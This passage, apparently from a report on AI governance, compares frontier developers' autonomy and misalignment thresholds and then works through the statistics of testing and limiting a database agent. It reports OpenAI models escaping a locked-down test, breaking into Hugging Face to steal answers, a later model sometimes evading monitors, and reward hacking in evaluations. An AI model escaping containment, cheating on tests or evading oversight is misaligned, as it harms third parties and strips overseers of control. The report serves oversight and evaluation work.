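Even then, the autonomy thresholds were hard to keep fixed. Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, set a threshold for models that could copy themselves and adapt without help. In 2024 the company turned it into a "checkpoint". Reaching it would prompt more tests and faster preparation but would not automatically require stronger safeguards. The company had concluded that these abilities, at the level it first had in mind, did not justify those safeguards.

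By February 2026 Anthropic was also finding it harder to rule out with confidence that a model had crossed its threshold for automating entry-level research. In its log of policy changes, Anthropic (2026) wrote that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but that ruling this out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". It published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway. Two weeks later, on 24 February, it replaced the policy with version 3.0.

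The new version made two large changes, and version 3.4 keeps both. For future models, Anthropic dropped the lists of controls as "overly rigid" and now asks what argument a developer should be able to make about its risk. It also separated what it will do from what it recommends for the whole industry because, it argues, total risk depends on every developer. If a careful company paused while others went ahead, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research.

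There is a good case for requiring developers to argue that their particular model is safe, rather than to complete a list of controls. A developer can tick off every control on a list written two years earlier and still have a dangerous model, because whoever wrote the list did not foresee how that model would fail.

Somebody has to judge the argument, which is a problem because companies may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment. Anthropic acknowledges this and would prefer third parties to decide. For now, its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision about its models. Anthropic must get an outside review only if the trust that oversees it asks for one, or if a report covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk. A missing control is also easier to spot than a weak argument,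 particularly for an employee under pressure to approve a release.

A more serious objection is that the commitment to pause is weaker. Anthropic promises to delay a highly capable model as needed if it has a clear lead over its competitors, or if those competitors can all make strong arguments for safety. It makes no such promise for a close race against a careless rival, the danger it gives as its reason for changing the policy, though it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. Anthropic may be right that a pause by one company would do little good, but a threshold that binds a company only when competition allows gives the public much less assurance than the 2024 commitment did.

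Anthropic did add some checks. At least 200 employees see each risk report in full, and about once a year an outside firm reviews whether the company followed its own procedures. If the case for going ahead relies heavily on the risk from other developers' models, the board and the trust must approve it. A company could keep these checks and also commit in advance to one response, such as barring a model past the threshold from unsupervised research until an outside reviewer has accepted the argument.

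### Google's levels for stealth

Google has moved in the opposite direction, from an illustration towards a rule. Version 3.0 of its *Frontier Safety Framework* (22 September 2025) had two levels for misalignment. A model would reach the first if it understood its own situation and could evade basic oversight well enough that, without extra safeguards, Google could not rule out the model significantly undermining human control. It would reach the second if Google could not rule this out even while monitoring the model's outputs, including its written reasoning.

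Google suggested automatic monitoring of that reasoning for the first level and offered only "future work" for the second. It described both levels as exploratory and set no criteria for deciding whether the risk was acceptable, so a model could have reached either level without Google having to do anything.

In version 3.1, Google merged misalignment with AI research into one category. It kept the first level almost word for word but made it a "tracked capability level", a new kind of threshold for harm that is significant but not severe. When a model reaches this level, Google must now periodically assess the remaining risk. Before releasing the model or putting it to high-risk use internally, Google must conclude that safeguards have made the risk acceptable or that the model is very unlikely to have the tendencies that would make it dangerous. Security must also be adequate.

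Google's definition of high-risk internal use is another improvement. The earlier version applied its rules on AI research to "large scale" internal deployment. The new definition is based on what the model is used for, such as building security infrastructure or automating AI research. A team of ten engineers using an agent to rebuild the company's security systems now counts, despite its small size.

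Google still does not define an "acceptable" level of risk. It has also removed the old second level and now covers more severe misalignment risk under the thresholds for automated research. A model that learned to evade monitoring without speeding up AI research would therefore stay at the lower level, even though the monitoring meant to contain it no longer worked.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

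OpenAI's lack of an autonomy threshold led to a public argument. On 5 February 2026, the company published the *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the safety report for a new coding agent that was the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity.

A table in the OpenAI framework lists what that rating requires. The safeguards column includes protection against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment", with no condition about autonomy. But a neighbouring column describes the risk that a model able to get round OpenAI's controls could, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, compromise the company's ability to track all its other risks.

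The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protection against misalignment. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI called its own wording "ambiguous" and said the extra safeguards were necessary only when a model had both High cyber capability and long-range autonomy, which it believed the model lacked.

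The Midas Project's reading is more natural, because a condition on a safeguard should appear next to it. OpenAI's reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a model that can't act alone for long has less chance to do damage. But it makes the safeguard depend on whether a model has long-range autonomy, for which OpenAI had published no threshold.

It had only a definition, under which the model can carry out a long series of actions, enough for something like a serious cyberattack, without a person directing it. The definition gave no minimum length for the series and no required success rate. In the system card, OpenAI described GPT-5.3-Codex as able to take on "long-running tasks". That shows why outsiders were unwilling to take the company's word, though it doesn't prove that the model could run a cyberattack alone. Outsiders could have checked a figure for the length of task a model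 can complete.

OpenAI's argument also fits better in another part of the framework. When a model needs safeguards against misalignment, OpenAI allows "lack of autonomous capability" as one of the claims that can support them. The company must then back its belief that the model lacks autonomy with evidence, and its internal safety group decides whether the evidence is enough. If the same belief exempts the model from the rule, the safeguards are never reviewed.

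OpenAI does grade autonomy in a separate document that it wrote to meet legal requirements. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* has three tiers for loss of control:

1. The model reliably completes complex tasks but falls short of human experts, and it deceives only in narrow situations after heavy prompting.
2. It roughly matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can reliably evade detection.
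3. It surpasses the best experts on most complex projects, works alone for extended periods, and can evade human control without monitors reliably noticing.

An agent that matched an expert but could not reliably hide its actions would fit neither of the first two tiers. OpenAI calls the tiers exploratory, except those for self-improvement. For models used only inside the company, the tiers apply in just "some cases".

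### The Hugging Face incident

Long-range autonomy stopped being a theoretical question in July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a locked-down test environment and reached the internet. The models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, then broke into Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* (Nolan, 2026), the fullest account of the reaction, reports that the models worked independently for days.

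OpenAI had already seen a model of this kind fail in new ways that tests before deployment had not caught. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), which OpenAI published on 20 July, reports that the failures happened during limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, and that OpenAI paused access to it. According to OpenAI, persistence helps such a model solve hard problems but also gives it more chances to do something nobody wanted.

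After the break-in, critics argued that at least one of the models had reached the Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of all severity levels in many well-defended systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal. If a model met this definition, the framework would require OpenAI to halt development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, told Nolan that the unreleased model looked "awfully like" it met the definition. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if this did not count, OpenAI needed to explain how the threshold worked.

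Tyler Johnson, who founded the Midas Project, agreed that a plain reading pointed to Critical, but he also saw how OpenAI could disagree. The definition mentions flaws "of all severity levels", and the flaws in this attack might not have included the most severe kind. His stronger argument concerned OpenAI's statement in February that GPT-5.3-Codex needed no extra safeguards because it lacked long-range autonomy. The model in this attack clearly had that autonomy, so he asked where the safeguards were.

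OpenAI did not tell Nolan whether the models were Critical. It called the incident unprecedented and said that it and outside advisers were reviewing what had happened, and that it would publish the results. Two weeks later, OpenAI wrote in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it had assessed its earlier models, including Sol, as High.

Part of the answer to Johnson's question came in August. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the monitoring was not running on the model that escaped. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do. This is a basic weakness of capability thresholds, because a safeguard applied only to models the developer believes are dangerous will not cover a model it has underestimated.

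The incident led OpenAI to pause one stage of its latest models' training for two weeks and to keep its largest planned training run on hold for longer, according to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company now requires monitoring of all such training, and of all tests with tools, for models at least as capable as Sol. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

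That last rule is a better threshold than anything in the 2025 framework because staff can see the event that triggers it, the deadline is a number, and doubt leads to a pause. It is also expensive, as OpenAI estimates that the monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers. Darren Kimura, who runs a company that makes AI control systems, told Fortune (2026) that smaller competitors may be unable to absorb such costs.

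### What OpenAI did when a model reached Critical

OpenAI soon had to apply the Critical threshold to another model, Astra, which had no part in the break-in. On 7 August it announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra. It paused the work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and let the rest continue.

It is sensible to treat a model as over a threshold when its developer cannot rule out that it is. A test can easily miss an ability, so waiting for proof would mean acting late. OpenAI's legal framework describes the same practice.

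In OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company confirmed on 1 September that Astra was Critical, the first model it had put at that level, and judged the new safeguards sufficient for release. It had restarted the large training run on 28 August, and it released the model as GPT-6 Astra on 3 September.

Whether OpenAI kept its promise depends on what "halt further development" meant. Critics can point out that some work on Astra never stopped after 7 August and that less than four weeks passed between the first warning and the release. OpenAI had also written in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but in mid-August it still described the update as forthcoming. In OpenAI's defence, it had promised to halt only until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard, and it had spent those weeks strengthening them at what it called "great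 cost". The framework did not define that standard, so OpenAI set it and decided that it had been met, while it had a product waiting for release.

The evidence that Astra is safer than Sol is mixed. OpenAI built a test around the incident, using tasks so hard that a model might attack the surrounding systems instead of solving them. Without its production safeguards, Sol tried to do so in 56% of these tests and Astra in none. But OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) also reports that Astra is harder to monitor. When researchers told it to evade the monitors, it sometimes succeeded. OpenAI has seen evasion mainly in response to such instructions, and Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol overall. Still, monitoring is now one of OpenAI's main protections during development, and the company's framework has no threshold for models that can reliably evade it. Google's discarded second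 level was meant to cover such models.

The safeguards also have drawbacks for the public. OpenAI acknowledged that its limits on Astra would block some legitimate work by organisations trying to fix their own security flaws, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

### What a usable autonomy threshold needs

These cases suggest four tests for an autonomy threshold. Its terms need definitions that two people would apply the same way. Its trigger has to be observable. The response has to be decided before anyone has a model to release. And the threshold has to cover use inside the company, including training and testing.

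| Threshold | Defined terms | Observable trigger | Response fixed in advance | Covers internal use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, sabotage | No | Access yes, subterfuge hardly | A published report, but no halt | Yes |
| Anthropic, automated research | Mostly | Partly, because pace is hard to attribute | Reports and monitoring, with a delay only in some competitive situations | Yes |
| Google, stealth | Partly | Tests, with doubt counting as crossing | A risk assessment, with "acceptable" undefined | High-risk uses, but not further development |
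| OpenAI, long-range autonomy | Partly | No level set | Undecided | Disputed |
| OpenAI, Critical cyber | Partly | Tests and expert judgement | A halt, until OpenAI specifies a standard | Yes |

Internal use is the easiest test to overlook, because people tend to think a model becomes dangerous when it is released. OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the Hugging Face incident, but the models were in an internal test where those safeguards were not in use. A rule like Google's, which does not require deployment safeguards for further development, might not have covered that test either.

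A developer could meet all four tests with a usage threshold. For example, an agent would cross the threshold if its login lets it change the code, data or monitoring for any model's training or safety tests, and it can take more than 20 actions before a person or a separate monitor reviews them. An agent that crosses the threshold could read those files but not change them until the head of security and an outside reviewer both approve. The rule would apply to every version of a model from the first time it runs with tools.

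Staff could check this from the agent's permissions and settings without judging how deceptive or capable the model is, so it would still work if they had underestimated the model. It would not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face, because those models went beyond the access they had. The developer would need a second trigger for such cases. If an agent were confirmed to have acted outside its authorised environment, every model at least as capable would lose access to tools until the same two people approved restoring it.

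The figure of 20 actions is invented, and a real developer could not derive such a figure from the probability of a catastrophe, just as Anthropic cannot derive its factor of 5 that way. The developer could choose a figure low enough for reviewers to follow what the agent has done, and lower it if they start missing things. The developer would also need capability thresholds for dangers that don't depend on the agent's access, such as a model helping a stranger build a weapon.

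## Testing whether an agent stays below its threshold

The company with the database has calculated how often its assistant, its agent without review and its agent with approved deletions may make an error that permanently destroys data. All three limits come from its decision to accept 0.1 losses a year. (All figures about the company are still invented.)

The managers don't yet know whether any of these systems meets its limit. Finding out would take fairly little effort for the approved deletions and more for the assistant. For the agent without review, it would take more tests than they could sensibly run.

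### Whole systems and whole jobs

A model's developer usually publishes test results for the model, but a company's agent includes more than the model. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that an organisation should test the agent as it has set it up, including the model version, supporting software, tools, logins and surroundings. An agent with read-only access in a sealed environment poses a different risk from the same product with a login to live systems. If managers test the agent with one login and then give it another with more rights, they have not tested the system now in use.

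The tests also have to cover whole trajectories. The managers could give the agent a copy of the database, ask it to delete the accounts that closed more than seven years ago, let it work until it stops, and compare the copy with what it should contain. This would expose an agent that mistook opening dates for closing dates, an error that a check of each command could miss. The comparison has to cover the whole database, because an agent can delete the right accounts and also damage something else. An agent that stops halfway has failed at the job but hasn't necessarily lost any data, so the managers should count unfinished jobs and data loss separately.

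Hsu and colleagues recommend testing the agent on a mix of routine jobs, difficult ones and requests just outside its remit. They would add tool failures, outdated data, conflicting instructions and instructions that an attacker has hidden in a document. They would also record each forbidden action that the agent attempted and the software blocked, because managers would want to know if an agent had tried to delete the backups, for example, even though it did no damage.

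The test copy must have its own passwords and no connection to the live database or the internet. A badly contained test can cause the kind of harm it is supposed to measure. For example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face while being tested.

### How many clean tests a limit needs

The rule for counting years without a catastrophe also applies to tests. To be 95% confident that the agent gets less than a share p of its deletions badly wrong, the managers need n tests in a row without such an error, where

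n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3 / p

The approximation works because ln 0.05 is about −3 and, when p is small, ln(1 − p) is about −p.

| System | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean tests needed | Equivalent years of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assistant | 1 in 50,000 suggestions | 150,000 | 1.5 |
| Agent without review | 1 in 10 million actions | 30 million | 30 |
| Agent with approved deletions | 1 in 500 deletions | 1,500 | 1.5 |

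The last column divides the number of tests by the number of suggestions, actions or deletions in a year. To show that an unreviewed agent causes at most one loss in ten years, the managers need 30 years' worth of its work without a loss. If reviewers catch 95% of the agent's errors, the managers need only a year and a half's worth.

If each test costs 10p in computing, testing costs £150 for the approved deletions, £15,000 for the assistant and £3 million for the unreviewed agent. The company would have to pay again whenever the developer replaced the model.

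These are the fewest tests that could support each limit, and a good agent can easily fail them. An agent with half the permitted error rate has only a 22% chance of getting through 1,500 deletions without an error. Even an agent with a tenth of the permitted rate would fail about one time in four. The managers could allow one error and run about 2,370 tests, or allow two and run about 3,150, with the same 95% confidence. They have to choose before they start, because if they add tests each time the agent fails and stop once the total is good enough to pass, they will pass agents that exceed the limit more than 5% of the time.

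The limit for approved deletions also assumes that approvers miss only 5% of bad ones, and that assumption needs its own test. Hsu and colleagues describe adding harmless but clearly wrong proposals to the approval queue, blocking them before they take effect, and counting how many the approvers catch. By the same formula, catching all 60 of 60 planted errors would show that the miss rate is below 5%. But approvers who miss 3%, which is within the limit, would have only a 16% chance of catching all 60. Planting 153 errors and allowing three misses gives the same confidence and makes these approvers more likely to pass. Some of the planted errors should arrive in busy weeks, when tired approvers are likely to miss more.

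The managers had also added a safety margin that tightened the agent's limit to one bad deletion in 5,000. Supporting that limit takes 15,000 tests with no bad deletions.

### Tests that count for less than one

The formula assumes that the tests are independent and resemble the agent's real work. Suppose the managers build 15 copies of the database, each with a different layout, and run 100 deletions on each. If the agent's errors all come from misreading a layout, the 100 deletions on one copy will all succeed or all fail. The 1,500 deletions then count as only 15 tests, and 15 tests without an error rule out only error rates above 18%.

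*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence of how models' errors repeat. It contains 136 sets of four closely related questions that most people find easy, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. Kelly and colleagues put each question to 18 models six times. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. To get all four questions in a set right on four tries each, a model must give 16 correct answers. Kelly and colleagues calculated that the same five models would do this 86% of the time on average.

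That is a big drop, but it would have been bigger if errors were independent. GPT-6.2 Astra, the best model, got 97.8% of single answers right. With independent errors, it would have gotten all 16 answers right for about 70% of the sets. It actually did so for 92.4%, because it tends to get the same questions wrong every time. It answered 97.5% of questions correctly on all four tries, barely below its 97.8% on a single try, so repeating a question revealed almost nothing. Asking a related question revealed much more, because failing one question in a set only weakly predicted failing the others.

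Other models were less consistent. On average across all 18 models, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got right on some tries but not others. The managers therefore need to repeat some runs, but they should spend most of their budget on new jobs.

Statisticians have a rough formula for how much correlated tests are worth. If n tests come in groups of k, and r is the correlation between results in the same group, the tests are worth about

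n / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

independent ones. Kelly and colleagues found correlations of 0.09 to 0.20 within their sets for the 12 best models. If the correlation within a database layout were 0.1, the company's 1,500 deletions on 15 layouts would be worth only about 138 tests, enough to support a limit of one error in 46. Running three deletions on each of 500 layouts would be worth 1,250.

Even independent tests can mislead the managers if the test cases are unrepresentative. Suppose 90% of real deletions are routine and 10% involve messy old records. The agent gets one in 5,000 routine deletions wrong but one in 50 of the messy ones, so its overall error rate is about one in 460, slightly worse than the limit. If the managers test only routine deletions, the agent has a 74% chance of passing all 1,500 tests.

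Tests can also overstate how often a model fails. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model had failed, so their scores are weak evidence of how often models fail on everyday questions. Tests designed to provoke failures are good for finding weaknesses, but the managers can't use the resulting failure rate in their formula.

When the permitted error rate is very low, mistakes in marking matter too. An AI model marked the answers in Kelly and colleagues' study, and a second model's audit suggested that about 0.3% of all answers might have been wrongly marked as incorrect. That rate hardly affects a ranking of models, but it is above the company's 0.2% limit, so a marker that made such mistakes could fail a perfect agent. A marker that accepted wrong answers could pass a bad agent. Using ordinary software to compare the database with the expected result is safer than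 asking a model to judge.

### Capability and reliability

The managers may not be able to replace the many tests they need to run with published results. Many of those results measure capability, meaning whether a model can do something at least some of the time, while the company's limits concern reliability, meaning how rarely the system goes wrong.

A model can be very likely to succeed at least once in 16 tries and much less likely to succeed every time. For every model that Kelly and colleagues tested, at least one of the 16 answers would be right in 98.5% to 100% of the sets. The share of sets with all 16 right ranged from 18.6% to 92.4%. Small differences between models on a single try also grew when all 16 answers had to be right. Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind GPT-6.2 Astra on one try and 29.4 points behind on all 16. Part of that gap came from refusals, which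 count as failures in the exam. But an agent that refused to delete an account would annoy the engineer without losing any data.

The best-known measure of agents' capability is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. METR pays skilled people to do tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the agent is predicted to succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the figure measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unsupervised.

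*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the time-horizon measure, found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's update of 20 November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. The best public models reached time horizons of 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

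These capabilities "are getting harder to measure", according to the full title of that update. METR had already warned that its earlier tasks gave unreliable readings above 16 hours. It has since added longer tasks and some that require judgement, where software can't simply check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), one such task was to design a new AI evaluation, and METR's staff considered none of the models' designs useful.

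The figures also depend on how analysts treat the human times. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong user, found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% under every variation tried. But a systematic error in the human times as large as the typical difference between two people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) compared 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for them than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

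### Where a 50% measure helps

Even with that uncertainty, a 50% measure can work well for a capability threshold, because someone who misuses an agent can often try again. If an agent has a 50% chance of completing a cyberattack and its attempts are independent, it has a 97% chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. A developer that waited until the agent succeeded 99% of the time would add safeguards far too late.

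OpenAI did not put a number on long-range autonomy, but a developer could define it using a time horizon. Suppose the developer required extra safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours on cybersecurity tasks. Since the true horizon could be 2.3 times the measured one, the developer should add those safeguards once it measures a horizon of about 3.5 hours. At the current pace of doubling, that would be roughly four months earlier than if it waited to measure 8 hours.

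The same measure can't show that the company's agent makes fewer than one bad deletion in 500. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) quotes METR's results for GPT-5, which had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50% success but only 25 minutes at 80%. A curve of the kind METR uses, drawn through those two points and extended to a failure rate of one in 500, gives a horizon of about four seconds. That estimate isn't reliable, because the curve extends far beyond the range that the data support. METR doesn't report a horizon even at 99% success. It says this would require many more tasks, all very short, and that a few broken ones could distort the result.

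An average success rate also does not show which jobs go wrong. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. The company would need to know which of these groups its own deletions resembled.

METR scores whether the agent completed the task, but the company's limit concerns whether it destroyed data. An agent with a 99% success rate might still occasionally delete a table it was only supposed to read, and one with a 50% success rate might stop safely every time it fails.

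### Benchmarks for harmful actions

Khoo and colleagues divide benchmarks that test directly for harmful behaviour into two broad groups. AgentHarm, AgentDojo, RedCode, CVEBench and Agent Security Bench assess whether models can complete harmful multi-step tasks, such as cyberattacks or fraud. ToolEmu and ToolSword examine how well and how safely models use tools.

These help a company choose between models and think of scenarios. A model that readily completes a fraud when asked is a poor choice for an agent that makes payments. But Khoo and colleagues point out that the first group doesn't help developers find the full range of risks in their own application, and that the second omits risks unrelated to tools, such as a misaligned model. In the company's most likely accident, its engineer makes a legitimate request and the agent misreads a date, so a model could refuse every harmful request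 in a benchmark and still lose the records.

A model can score low because it refused to carry out the attack or because it tried and was too weak to finish. A model that tried and failed could become dangerous after an upgrade, so evaluators should report refusals and failed attempts separately.

A benchmark's size also limits how low a failure rate it can establish. Kelly and colleagues' exam has 544 questions, enough to separate good models from bad ones. But if an agent passed all 544 independent scenarios in a safety benchmark, the result would support only the claim that it fails in no more than about one scenario in 180.

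In OpenAI's test after the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack the surrounding systems, but how reassuring that is depends on the number of runs. By the same arithmetic, 100 clean runs rule out only attack rates above 3%, and 1,000 rule out rates above 0.3%. Those percentages apply only to tasks designed to tempt a model into attacking. Astra's rate could be lower on ordinary work, or it could misbehave in situations the test didn't include.

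### From the test to the workplace

Agents often do worse at real work than benchmarks suggest. METR describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than most paid work, because they are self-contained and have clear criteria for success. It found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that they scored substantially lower when people judged the work as a whole than when it was checked automatically. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that the research organisation Epoch AI tried six models on its own work, including the two that lead its capability index. None met the standard it expects of employees.

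In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) attempts to measure the gap between agents' performance on benchmarks and at work. He finds that, at 80% success, time horizons estimated from benchmarks are 33 times as long as the one OpenAI reports from its internal work and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam had to convert scores on a different index into time horizons, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's. The ratios also concern success at tasks, so they don't show that agents cause 33 times as much damage at work. They are still a good reason to distrust a failure rate from somebody else's benchmark.

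An agent can also look more capable or safer in a test than it is. METR checks its runs for "reward hacks", where an agent gets a passing score without properly doing the task, and several people review the suspicious runs. A model that recognises a test might behave more carefully than it would in real use.

The company can narrow the gap by replaying real jobs. It can restore old backups as test copies and have the agent carry out the years of requests that its engineers have already handled. For new requests, the agent could work on a copy while an engineer makes the real change. Testing on new requests is the most realistic option, but at 1,000 deletions a year it would take 18 months to collect 1,500, and the developer may have replaced the model by then. The company can therefore use old jobs to collect enough deletions and new ones to check whether the work has changed.

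Results from tests in the company's own environment are hard to compare with other organisations' results. Hsu and colleagues describe a trade-off, since a shared test environment allows comparison but differs from each organisation's real systems. They want testers to report, with every result, how the test's tools, data, permissions and failure conditions differed from the real ones. Realism matters more than comparison when deciding whether an agent meets a limit.

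### When testing cannot settle the matter

The company will not run 30 million tests on the unreviewed agent. It can still reduce the number it needs. Putting the formula for the error limit into the formula for the number of tests gives

n ≈ 3 × N × m / T

where, as before, N is the number of risky occasions per year, m the share of errors that get past review and T the threshold in losses per year. If the agent makes only 100 deletions a year, with approval, 150 clean tests are enough. After 1,500 clean tests, the managers can let it make 1,000. They could begin with the smaller number and expand as results accumulate, provided that the model and its permissions stay the same. Combining 1,000 small deletions into 100 large ones would not help, because each error would destroy more data.

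Narrower permissions can make statistical testing unnecessary. For the agent's other 999,000 actions, the managers gave it a login that can't delete or overwrite anything. Instead of measuring how often the model tries to, they can log in with the same rights, attempt every kind of destructive command, and confirm that the database rejects each one. Ordinary software responds the same way every time as long as nobody changes its settings, so a few dozen attempts may be enough. The managers should still run this check even if a policy says the login is read-only. Hsu and colleagues give the example of an agent whose policy specifies read-only access but whose login can write.

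Stray passwords are a similar case. It would take 6 million tests with no misuse to support a claim that the agent meets the managers' limit of one misused password in 2 million actions, so it is much quicker to search the configuration files and remove the passwords.

Where neither approach is enough, the managers should treat the threshold as crossed, as OpenAI did when it could not rule out that Astra had reached its Critical level. Whoever wants to run the agent must then show that it is below the threshold. For ordinary losses, the managers might reasonably accept weaker evidence, such as 90% confidence, if the agent seems clearly better than the engineers who would otherwise do the work.

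The managers have less reason to do so for the loss of all the customer records. At a threshold of one chance in 1,000 per year, even the agent with approved deletions would need 150,000 clean tests, and the unreviewed agent would need 3 billion. They would do better to keep the backups where neither agent's login can reach them, and to test that by trying to delete one.

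## Setting limits that apply while the agent runs

Suppose the company's agent completes 1,500 test deletions without an error and the managers put it to work. (The company's figures are still invented.) The tests support the limit of one bad deletion in 500, but that limit keeps losses to 0.1 a year only if the agent makes at most 1,000 deletions a year and does everything else with a login that can't delete, and if its approvers miss no more than 5% of bad deletions. Those conditions can change after the agent passes its tests. A year later, it might be making 3,000 deletions a year, and the approvers might have stopped reading the requests.

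The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), joint guidance from six cybersecurity agencies in five countries, describes a hypothetical case of this kind. An organisation gives a purchasing agent broad access to its finance, email and contract systems, and reviews those permissions only at deployment. Over time, other agents come to rely on it. An attacker then takes over a minor tool that the agent uses, and can change contracts and approve payments without triggering an alert. The access was too broad from the start, but it became more dangerous as other agents came to rely on the purchasing agent, and nobody could have measured that added risk at deployment.

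### From the threshold to the limits

The managers can go through the assumptions behind their calculation and set an operating limit to enforce each one.

| Assumption | Operating limit |
|---|---|
| The agent can delete records only through the approved route | Its everyday login can't delete or overwrite, and none of its logins can reach the backups |
| It makes 1,000 deletions a year | The database refuses any more than that, or more than 40 in a week |
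| One bad deletion does limited damage | No command can delete more than 500 records |
| A person checks every deletion | The database holds each deletion until someone approves it |
| Someone would notice if the agent went wrong | It stops after 24 hours or 3,000 actions until a person has reviewed a sample |
| The model and permissions are the ones the managers tested | Any change to either suspends the agent until they repeat the tests |

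Some limits cap the damage without anyone having to estimate how often the agent fails. Suppose a second agent can pay customers up to £500 a day in refunds, and someone checks the payments every seven days. The most it can wrongly pay out before a person looks is

daily cap × days between reviews = £500 × 7 = £3,500

If the managers will accept only £1,000, they can lower the cap to about £140 a day or check every two days. More frequent checks take more staff time, but a lower cap would delay genuine refunds.

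The £3,500 figure holds however badly the model behaves, as long as the payment software enforces the cap and the agent can't change it. Instructing the agent to spend no more than £500 doesn't guarantee this, because the agent could misread or lose the instruction. Koch would usually put these controls where software passes the agent's request to a tool, because the software can still block the request there. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that has mistaken opening dates for closing dates would probably consider its deletions routine and not ask for approval.

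The managers also need conditions for suspending the agent. An agent exactly at its limit would propose two bad deletions a year on average. If the managers suspend the agent at the fifth in a year, there is about a 5% chance that they will suspend one that is exactly at its limit. But an agent with twice the permitted error rate would still have a 63% chance of avoiding suspension that year, so the managers need quicker triggers as well. They could suspend the agent after three bad deletions in a month, after any permanent loss of data, or after any attempt to reach the backups or change its own permissions.

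An attempt that the database blocks does no damage, but it would probably count as what NIST, NSA and CISA call a "near-miss", an event that carried a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident. They advise organisations to define criteria and severity scores for near-misses as well as incidents. The response can be more limited than a full shutdown. After a third bad deletion, for example, the database could withdraw the agent's right to delete but let it continue reading.

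### Approval before an action and review after it

An approver who spots a bad deletion can prevent it, while a reviewer who finds it in the log the next morning can only stop the agent from doing it again and repair the damage, if that is possible. But approval is slower and usually takes more staff time. An agent that needs approval at two in the morning may have to wait until nine, and someone has to look at every request, whereas a reviewer can check a sample.

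Reviewing a random sample of actions is a good way to find repeated errors that people can still repair, but it is likely to miss a single disastrous one. If reviewers check a random 5% of actions, they have only a 5% chance of seeing any particular mistake. If the agent makes the same mistake on 60 accounts, the chance that at least one is in the sample is 1 − 0.95^60, or about 95%.

According to Koch, a limit is worth enforcing before the agent acts if the harm would be hard to undo, the software can see the relevant facts in time, and the rule is precise. A rule that a person must approve purchases above €5,000 meets all three criteria. A requirement to rank suppliers fairly can't be turned into a precise check, so Koch leaves it to careful design, periodic audits and human review of exceptions.

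For the company, the choice might look like this:

| Harm | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to undo | Marking the wrong account for deletion in 30 days | Review a sample within the 30 days |
| Irreversible but minor, and too frequent to approve | Sending a customer a confusing email | Cap the number per day and review a sample |
| Irreversible and serious | Deleting up to 500 records | Approval before each deletion |
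| Too severe to risk on one person's judgement | Deleting the backups | No permission, even with approval |

Irreversibility can't be the only test for whether an action needs human approval. Sending an email is irreversible, but if the company made a person approve 1,000 emails a day, that person would soon stop reading them.

### Whether approvers catch mistakes

The limit of one bad deletion in 500 came from dividing the threshold of 0.1 losses a year by 1,000 deletions and then by a 5% miss rate. A higher miss rate makes the limit stricter and increases the number of clean tests needed to support it.

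| Bad deletions that approvers miss | Highest acceptable error rate | Clean tests needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1 in 500 | 1,500 |
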